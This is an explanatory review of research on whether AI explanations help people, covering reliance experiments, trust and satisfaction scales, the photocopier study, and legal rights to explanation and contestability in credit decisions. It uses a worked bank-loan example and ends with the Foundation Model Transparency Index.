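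People who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) higher than people with no help. But they scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received explanations would beat a randomly chosen person who received only the advice about 52.5% of the time.

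Even that estimate may be too high, because the benefit was larger in weaker studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag covered only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, so the result might not apply to explanations that language models write.

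Average accuracy also doesn't show the two rates that define appropriate reliance. An overall effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations or, as with explanation A, that they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, and the gains and losses cancelled out. These problems need different remedies, so it would help if more experiments reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

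Two meta-analyses by another team compare people working with AI to people and AI working separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer studies and extract their results, and found 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the small share of results where the researchers had also tested the AI alone.

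*AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result seems more favorable to explanations than Haag's, but it is weaker evidence because it compares different studies, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it does not show cause and effect. Haag compared people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received AI advice without one.

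The 2024 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In those cases, people must sometimes have overruled advice they should have followed. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid more attention to the opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice. As models improve, rejecting correct advice is likely to become the more harmful mistake in many jobs. If the bank's model is already better than its officer, an explanation that makes her more sceptical could reduce her over-reliance and still lead to worse lending decisions.

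## Questionnaires on trust and satisfaction

A questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas counting people's right and wrong decisions takes many hours and requires cases with known answers. The bank could ask its loan officer how much she trusts the model, or ask Bob whether he was satisfied with the explanation for refusing him a loan. Their answers would also be the only direct evidence of how they feel about the system.

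### Building and checking a trust scale

People may interpret a single question such as "Do you trust this system?" in different ways, so researchers usually average the answers to several statements. The most widely used set for machines is the Trust in Automation Scale, which has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are mostly favourable, such as "The system is dependable". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse those five ratings before averaging, so a 2 becomes a 6. Few researchers had tested the scale thoroughly in the more than 20 years before McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) ran three checks on it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

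One check is internal consistency, which is whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements with an average correlation *r* between pairs, its standardised form is

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between statements. A high alpha shows that the statements measure something in common, but not that they measure trust. Alpha also rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of 0.3, three statements give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84.

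Scores should also change when the system's quality changes. McGrath and colleagues had 270 Americans read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. People who read that the assistant had recommended a good plan gave it an average trust score of 5.03. Those who read that the plan it had recommended had poor reception and too little data gave it 3.38. In a second study, an assistant that ranked plans by quality scored 5.09, and one that secretly put sponsored plans first scored 2.83.

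But participants learned about the sponsorship from the story. A real customer would not know about it and might rate the assistant as honest. The check therefore shows that scores respond to the quality people know about, which may differ from the system's actual quality.

The remaining check is whether scores predict behaviour. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what people actually do, only whether they intended to follow each system's recommendations. Together with factors such as age and a general tendency to trust machines, the scores explained at least 70% of the variation in those intentions. This is limited evidence, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting about a system they had only read about, and "I am confident in the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

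They also made a three-statement version for measuring trust repeatedly during a task. People rate whether they are confident in the assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. The alpha is 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between the statements, so people are answering almost the same question three times. The short scale separated good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale did.

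The short version omits the statements about deception and integrity because they contributed less to its reliability and predictions. Trust on the short scale still fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant hid its sponsorship, but the score alone would not show whether people thought the assistant was dishonest or bad at its job. A bank would need to know which, because the two problems have different remedies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to such scales, describes a 19-item alternative with a separate score for the developers' intentions.

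### Trust scores and actual reliance

When researchers measure behaviour, trust scores predict it less well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed an AI's advice more often, but the scores explained only 18% of the variation. Even this figure should be interpreted cautiously, because the paper also reports negative correlations within the separate experimental groups. Both results could be true if the groups differed in average trust and average agreement, but a person's score would then be a poor predictor of their behaviour.

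Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI, citing its hallucinations and poor math, but relied on it heavily. Social barriers discouraged them from asking human experts, whom they trusted more. A university that asked these students only about trust would underestimate how much they use AI.

### The photocopier experiment

Weller's worry that companies might soothe users with empty explanations comes from an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Weller reports that 60% agreed when the experimenter gave no reason, 93% when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") and 94% when it was real ("because I'm in a rush").

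Those figures cover only small favours, where the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The original paper also gives results for large favours:

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. The real reason may have helped, but the effect was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to requests that take little effort, and pay attention to the reason when a request takes more.

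The famous result depends on very few people, with 14 agreeing when given an empty reason and 9 when given none. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), considers the experiment too noisy to support strong conclusions. He also points out that, with small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The empty reason therefore raised agreement only half as much as the real one.

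Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes ran two similar photocopier experiments, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the original finding. In another of her experiments, people were more willing to help someone who felt sick than someone who did not want to wait, so they were apparently listening to the reason.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication. In it, an empty reason increased compliance by 0.67 standard deviations, but the researchers had excluded 34 of the 163 participants. In their own trial, Heino and colleagues texted 280 Finnish students daily reminders to wear an activity monitor. The half whose messages included a reason beginning with "because" wore the monitor no longer than the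 others.

Empty reasons probably work sometimes, mostly when little is at stake. They are a concern when a company wants people to click on a product or keep an app open, but less so for Bob, who has lost a loan and has good reason to read the bank's letter closely.

### Explanations that taught people nothing

The photocopier experiment measured compliance, so it does not show whether people found the empty reason satisfying. Shymanski, Brue and Sen measured both satisfaction and performance in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). They asked 189 Americans, recruited online, to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Waiting brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long the person will live, which participants could see. It can also depend on a spouse's pension. An existing online calculator supplied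 the right answers.

Participants had seven and a half minutes for ten practice scenarios, then the same time for ten test scenarios containing 18 choices. After each practice scenario, everyone saw the best ages and the size of their own errors. The three groups, each of 63 people, differed in what else they saw:

- One group saw no explanation.
- One group saw an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual."
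- One group saw an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments.

Nobody saw explanations during the test, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows the average number of years between people's choices and the best age.

| Explanation during practice | Error in practice | Error in test |
|---|---|---|
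| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had seen actionable explanations did better in the test than people who had seen empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who had seen no explanation is less certain. The difference in error could be due to chance (p = 0.073), although they earned significantly larger bonuses (p = 0.036). Empty explanations were about as useful as no explanation, since a statistical test ruled out a difference of half a year or more.

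After the test, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent differed by at most half a point between empty and actionable explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction surveys alone cannot show whether an explanation helps people understand.

The result is narrower than that. Two of the three statements about the agent concerned enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an assistant that teaches them nothing. Three other statements concerned the explanations' power to explain, such as whether they had helped people understand the scenarios. Actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on these, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). But with groups of 63, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or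 more, so people may still have noticed which explanations were better. The results for satisfaction with the practice session were similarly inconclusive.

Some ratings were also correlated with performance. People who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings for explanatory power (a correlation of −0.32 with error) and for the practice session (−0.39). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relationship with error (−0.07). The first two correlations are not clear support for using questionnaires, because participants saw their error after each test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. Those who had done well may have assumed that the practice and explanations had helped.

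Few users get such feedback in ordinary life. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. A questionnaire may therefore be more accurate if people take a test first, but the evaluator would then already have test results and less need for the questionnaire.

### When ratings match quality

Ratings seem to match quality best when people can see the quality for themselves. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people did not trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, inaccurate explanations lowered trust, while accurate ones did not significantly change it. The match was still imperfect, because adding explanations also lowered trust in a classifier that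 was right 97% of the time.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human advisor. Trust in the advisor fell when the advisor made a visible mistake, even though someone always corrected it and the final schedule was valid. This was reasonable, since the mistake was evidence about the advisor's competence. But trust in the AI assistant did not rise when it corrected the mistake.

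Ratings are more likely to differ from actual quality when people cannot easily check what they see. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether the results were accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The experiment had 4,927 participants, including a comparison group that saw traditional search results. Reference links raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Messages saying that most other users had found an answer helpful also raised trust, although the percentages in them were random. Highlighting the AI's confidence in its statements lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low.

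People's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable too, as the experiments by Baer and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues showed. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies and found a correlation of only 0.055 between how much people thought they knew about AI and how well they did on tests. All three studies came from one research programme, so the correlation may differ elsewhere.

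Researchers still use ratings as their main outcome. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave 128 people charts of feature attributions and other explanations, with and without a description written by a language model. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. This is good evidence that people found the charts easier to follow with a description. But the study did not test whether people better understood the models being explained, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

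### Public comfort and the deployer's interest

For some purposes, how people feel is part of the outcome. Weller wants society to become comfortable with AI's strengths and limits, and only people can report whether they are comfortable. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same information less when they believed AI had produced it, which no accuracy test would have revealed. Ratings can also alert a company to explanations that people find confusing or insulting. But measuring whether the public also understands AI's strengths and limits requires survey questions with right answers.

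Because a high trust score can reflect either warranted trust or persuasion, an evaluator should test each explanation method on both a sound model and a faulty one, as Adebayo and colleagues did with dog-breed classifiers. Suppose the bank does this with two methods and gets the following average trust scores on a seven-point scale:

| | Sound model | Faulty model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
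| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Method A | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Method B | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Method A makes people trust both models more, but only method B helps them tell the models apart. A bank that wanted the highest trust score would choose method A whether its own model was sound or faulty.

This matters most when the explanations are for the bank's customers. The bank gains from their trust whether or not it is warranted, and it can keep rewording the explanations until satisfaction rises. *How do I fool you?* (2019) examined this danger by asking domain experts whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it for bail decisions. The experts saw different explanations of the same model, some of them misleading. The misleading ones could win their trust despite a warning that the explanations described only correlations.

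Lenders had this incentive long before they used AI. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine legally required home loan disclosures, describes how they can use empty explanations to talk borrowers out of worrying about bad terms. A borrower reassured this way would probably give the salesperson a good rating, but someone would have to read the loan terms to find out whether the reassurance was justified.

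## Legal analysis of explanations for people affected by a decision

A person refused a bank loan may want to understand the decision, get a better one next time, or show that this one was wrong. Researchers call a path to a better result next time *recourse*, and the ability to have a wrong decision changed *contestability*. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that the two start from opposite assumptions. A person who wants recourse accepts that the bank judged them correctly and looks for something to change about themselves, while someone who contests the refusal believes they would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that will persuade the bank.

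### One refusal, three aims

Suppose the bank's model gives applicants penalty points, and the bank refuses anyone with more than 6. Bob has 9.5:

- 4 points because he has a short credit history and is also using most of his credit card limit (either one alone would cost him nothing)
- 3 points for a missed payment
- 2.5 points for applying to several lenders recently

The points come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, though the limit of 6 is invented. The bank's letter gives two reasons, the missed payment and the recent applications.

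If Bob only wants to understand the refusal, the letter is reasonably good. Both reasons it gives are true, and together they account for 5.5 of his 9.5 points. But he doesn't learn that the largest penalty came from something else.

The letter is a poor guide to getting a loan next time. He would still have too many points without the missed payment (6.5) or without the recent applications (7), so he would need to fix both. Paying down his credit cards alone would be enough, because it would bring him to 5.5 points. A counterfactual explanation could include this information.

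Suppose Bob paid off his cards months ago and the credit agency never updated his file. The refusal is then wrong by the bank's own rules, but the letter gives him no reason to check his card balance. A counterfactual explanation might help by luck. If the bank tells him that he would have got the loan with a lower balance, he will realise that it has the wrong figure. But the bank could just as truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with a longer credit history, which would not reveal the error. A copy of the data the bank used would reveal it immediately, without explaining anything about the model.

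### What the law asks for

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method for selecting the reasons.

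In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator said that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. The legal test of a notice is therefore whether its reasons are accurate. The law is also meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors, but lenders do not have to show that their notices achieve either aim.

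The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is narrower in scope but more ambitious. It applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions explanations only in its preamble.

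The main ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused CK, a woman in Austria, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. But the agency gave CK a score that implied very good credit. It also told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, such as socio-demographic data. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the enforcement authority decided that CK had already received enough information. She went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

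The court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right is mainly meant to let them give their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

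The Austrian judges had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. Their expert had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way over about a year, so she could compare them with her own. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but said that the agency must explain how it reached the result it actually used and that people can check their data through a separate right of access.

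The ruling therefore treats explanations as a way to help people contest a decision, but the standard they must meet is whether they are relevant and clear. A company could meet that standard with a letter that never helps anyone reverse a mistake. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute. CK had first won in court more than five years earlier.

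Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The preamble, as published by Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. As with the GDPR, there is no test for whether an explanation does this.

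Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Bob if a loan officer made the final decision based on the model's recommendation. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

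The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The official text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to the wording of Article 86, but the page gives no start date, so anyone who wants to use the right would need to check whether the amendments changed the date.

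### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Because US law leaves the choice of method to lenders, a bank has to decide which of many factors count as principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use it to test their view that evaluators should justify each choice behind a faithfulness score by the explanation's purpose. The procedure has four steps:

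1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
3. Start from the reference profile and switch the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk. Average the results over every possible order.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

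In Bob's case, the missed payment always adds 3 points and the recent applications 2.5. His credit history adds nothing if it switches before his card balance does, but 4 points if it switches afterwards. The two orders are equally common, so credit history and card balance each add 2 points on average. A notice with two reasons therefore lists the missed payment and the recent applications.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure picks the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness score. The score replaces random groups of the applicant's factors, *D*, with the reference values, and tests whether the predicted risk falls more when *D* contains more of the named reasons:

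score = correlation between [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* replaced) ] and [ share of the named reasons that are in *D* ]

This lets them ask which parts of the score the legal setting supports, and they find good grounds for using a reference profile close to the bank's approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score.

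Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger one, set at the favourable 75th percentile for each feature. This could change the reasons an applicant is given. Suppose Bob earns $45,000, people who barely qualify earn $40,000, and the strong profile has an income of $90,000. Compared with the strong profile, Bob's income might look like the main reason for his refusal, even though he earns more than many people who got a loan.

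How to treat combined effects remains unsettled. Dividing the 4 points between credit history and card balance avoids counting those points twice. This makes sense if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the total, but the law does not define them that way. If the notice should help applicants correct errors or improve their position, it should probably mention the card balance, because changing that alone would remove more points than fixing either of the named factors.

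Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. If two facts each trigger the same penalty, changing only one of them has no effect, so the notice would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the bank must justify its choice, but they don't offer a replacement. They also leave other parts of the score, such as the use of a correlation, for later work.

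A bank could avoid the problem in Bob's case by grouping credit history and card balance into one factor at the start. That factor would get all 4 points and come first in the notice. But this only moves the choice to an earlier step, and a bank that wanted to hide an embarrassing reason could split it into several small factors.

### Errors in the decision and errors nearby

Even an accurate notice may not help someone who thinks the bank made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because people with the applicant's true characteristics repay often enough to meet the bank's threshold. Nobody can observe the first kind of error when the bank decides, so most challenges have to be based on the second.

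A popular view is that explanations help because people can compare them with common sense. For example, Bob might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved his chances, which sounds like a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation and prove what follows if common sense is right, under some technical conditions:

| Explanation | What Bob might find suspicious | What it can establish |
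|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Someone almost identical would have got the loan | The bank would make a wrong decision about Bob or someone similar |
| LIME | Asking for a larger loan would have improved his chances | The model misjudges the probability of repayment for Bob or someone similar |
| Anchors (a tool that finds conditions under which the decision almost never changes) | The model treats some facts as enough for refusal, although he has others that should be enough for approval | The bank would make a wrong decision about Bob or someone similar |

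None of these shows that the bank was wrong about Bob. If someone almost identical would have got the loan, the mistake might be approving that person. Most models make some mistakes among similar cases, so finding one is weak evidence about any particular decision. Common sense can also be wrong. A bank may properly refuse a 17-year-old and lend to an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and it may have reason to be cautious about very high incomes, which sometimes go with irregular earnings.

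Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. The bank could train many models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed, and report how many would have approved Bob. If the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used, then

probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

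If 70 of 100 models refuse Bob and 30 approve him, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. The split shows how much the result depended on chance.

But this evidence seems too weak to justify reversing the decision. The formula gives the risk of a wrong decision before the bank picks a model. Once a model has refused Bob, the refusal is wrong only if approval was the correct decision, and the 30 models that would approve him don't show that it was. Their disagreement is a good reason for a person to review his application. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't show that a decision was correct either, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

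An error in the data is much stronger evidence. If Bob can prove that his card balance is zero, and the model approves him with the corrected figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To show this, he needs access to the data the bank used and a way to run the model on corrected values.

A person affected by a decision might also have relevant information that the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce early drafts or a document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more information into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, a bank has no model that can weigh whatever information an applicant brings, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

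Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to give one's point of view would cover new information, and the preamble requires companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The 2025 ruling supports this reading for personal data, which people can check through their right of access. It gives less support for a right to learn how other models would have decided, since it does not mention other models. Freiesleben and colleagues also think common explanation methods alone should not count as adequate compliance, whereas the court was willing to accept information much like a counterfactual as sufficiently clear. A court could accept such an explanation as clear and still find that it gave the person no real chance to contest the decision, but the 2025 ruling did not make that finding.

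### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but less so. One reason is that they use a lower standard, counting evidence as useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review, even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision. Another is that they include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out.

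Counterfactuals help most in showing discrimination. If an applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for a complaint. He doesn't need to show that race was the main reason. In other cases, the counterfactual is only part of what the person needs to show. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. He needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He also needed to show that his illness had lowered the score and was not relevant to the job, which his earlier job reports could help establish.

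Huang and Grote also imagine a vegan whom a medical model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so this is a sensible rule for most people. But he has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the rule doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual does not prove that the prediction is wrong, but he can use it to work out which medical fact to bring up. This suggests that the two papers' positions are closer than they look, because an explanation that is not enough to overturn a decision may still help someone find evidence to challenge it successfully.

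Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, which makes it hard to get the right one. Those chosen as advice for next time leave out features such as age that could reveal discrimination. Combinations of characteristics also matter, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or male applicants in general. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. A company that chooses which counterfactual to give can pick a harmless one from the many available.

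Counterfactual explanations reveal wrong data only by chance, as in Bob's case. Huang and Grote therefore recommend simply asking applicants to confirm their data, which Freiesleben and colleagues would also support.

Both papers also propose letting people run the model on inputs of their choice. Huang and Grote argue that this would take some power away from the company, because applicants could test their own suspicions. The number of attempts would have to be limited, since a model's answers can reveal private information or allow someone to copy the model. Most people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who have legal and statistical knowledge. They accept that this would be expensive and leave open how much expense is reasonable.

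### Whether contesting requires an explanation

Huang and Grote report that some legal scholars, including Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) and Brkan (2019), derive a right to explanation from the right to contest, arguing that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in CK's case. It held that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision do not get the full protection that the right to contest is meant to give them.

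This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, because an explanation could be necessary for contesting a decision without being sufficient. But the example of wrong data shows that an explanation is not always necessary. Bob can prove that his card balance is wrong without knowing anything about how the model works, as long as he can see his file. If a right to explanation exists to support the right to contest, it should cover any information that helps people contest decisions, not only a list of reasons. Huang and Grote define contestability in terms of information for much the same reason.

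### Legal experts judge four kinds of explanation

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions what they thought of explanations produced by current tools. They contacted about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank in the scenario used a model to refuse loans to high-risk customers. The researchers had trained the model on real German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. Each expert saw explanations for two refused customers. The model had correctly rated one as high-risk and wrongly rated the other. Everyone saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, made with SHAP, and two of three explanations of the individual decision:

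| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart for the whole model | 9 | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| SHAP charts for this decision | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| DiCE (examples of similar customers who would get the loan) | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
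| LORE (a rule behind the refusal and a rule for getting the loan) | 4 | Evenly split between no and undecided | Mixed |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They preferred explanations of the individual decision, and several wanted plain text instead of charts. One said in an interview that the explanations were a good intermediate stage but not a finished product.

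One expert's comments on DiCE illustrate the difference between recourse and contestability. To this expert, the explanation seemed good for making customers happy, because they could improve their finances and apply again, but it did not help to assess the risk of discrimination. Another expert thought that customers who received the SHAP charts "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to ask further questions.

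The experts gave similar answers about both customers, even though the bank had refused one of them by mistake. They mostly cared about how the model worked, whatever the result. State and colleagues therefore combined the two sets of answers. This makes sense for a study of legal opinion, but it means the results do not show whether any of the explanations would help reveal a mistake. A follow-up study could test this with the same materials by giving experts the explanations without telling them which customer the model had misjudged, and counting how often they identified that customer.

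The study is also too small to rank the tools, especially since only four people saw LORE. It included no customers and assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations voluntarily. In the questionnaires, the experts saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, although some raised such conflicts in the interviews. A real bank that expects a challenge might choose its explanations differently, as Bordt and colleagues warn.

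### Counting reversals

None of these studies and rulings measured whether people who receive explanations challenge decisions more often, or whether they win more often. State and colleagues collected expert opinions, and the other two papers on contestability rely on proofs and imagined cases. They give good reasons to expect some information to be more useful than other information, but they don't show how many wrong decisions that information would correct.

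A bank could find out by sending different letters to refused applicants at random. It would have to count the right thing, however. Suppose it sends each of two letters to 1,000 people, 100 of whom it refused by mistake:

| | People who challenge the refusal | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 200 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 900 |
| Letter B | 80 | 45 of 100 | 5 of 900 |

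Letter A leads to more challenges and more reversals (60 compared with 50), but letter B leads to more than twice as many corrected mistakes. A regulator who counted only complaints or successful appeals would wrongly prefer letter A.

The bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, but it can check whether their data was wrong. It could take a random sample of refused applications, verify the information in them, and rerun the model with any errors corrected. The sample would need to include people who never complained, because people don't complain if their refusal letter gives them no reason to suspect a mistake.

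The result would also depend on what happens after someone complains. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), 14 experts on AI regulation and design discussed an algorithm that French authorities use to flag possible welfare fraud. They distinguished between going to court and using other channels, and between challenges by one person and by a group. One applicant who finds an error in his file may get his refusal reversed, while a group that compares its members' refusals may find a fault that affects thousands of people. A count of individual appeals would include the group's success as a single case, or miss it if the bank changed its model without reopening old decisions.

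## Scores, standards and compliance records for public disclosure

Applicants refused by a bank can compare their letters, but they can't see how the bank tested its model or what its staff knew about the model's faults. Regulators, accident investigators and the public depend on companies to release this kind of information. Most measures of public transparency count released documents because they are easy to count.

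### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

The best-known transparency score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer.

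The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent, which found extra information on about 13 indicators per company but missed some information that people had found. Two researchers then independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

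Each company had a week to reply to its draft scores, and some replies led to long exchanges. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

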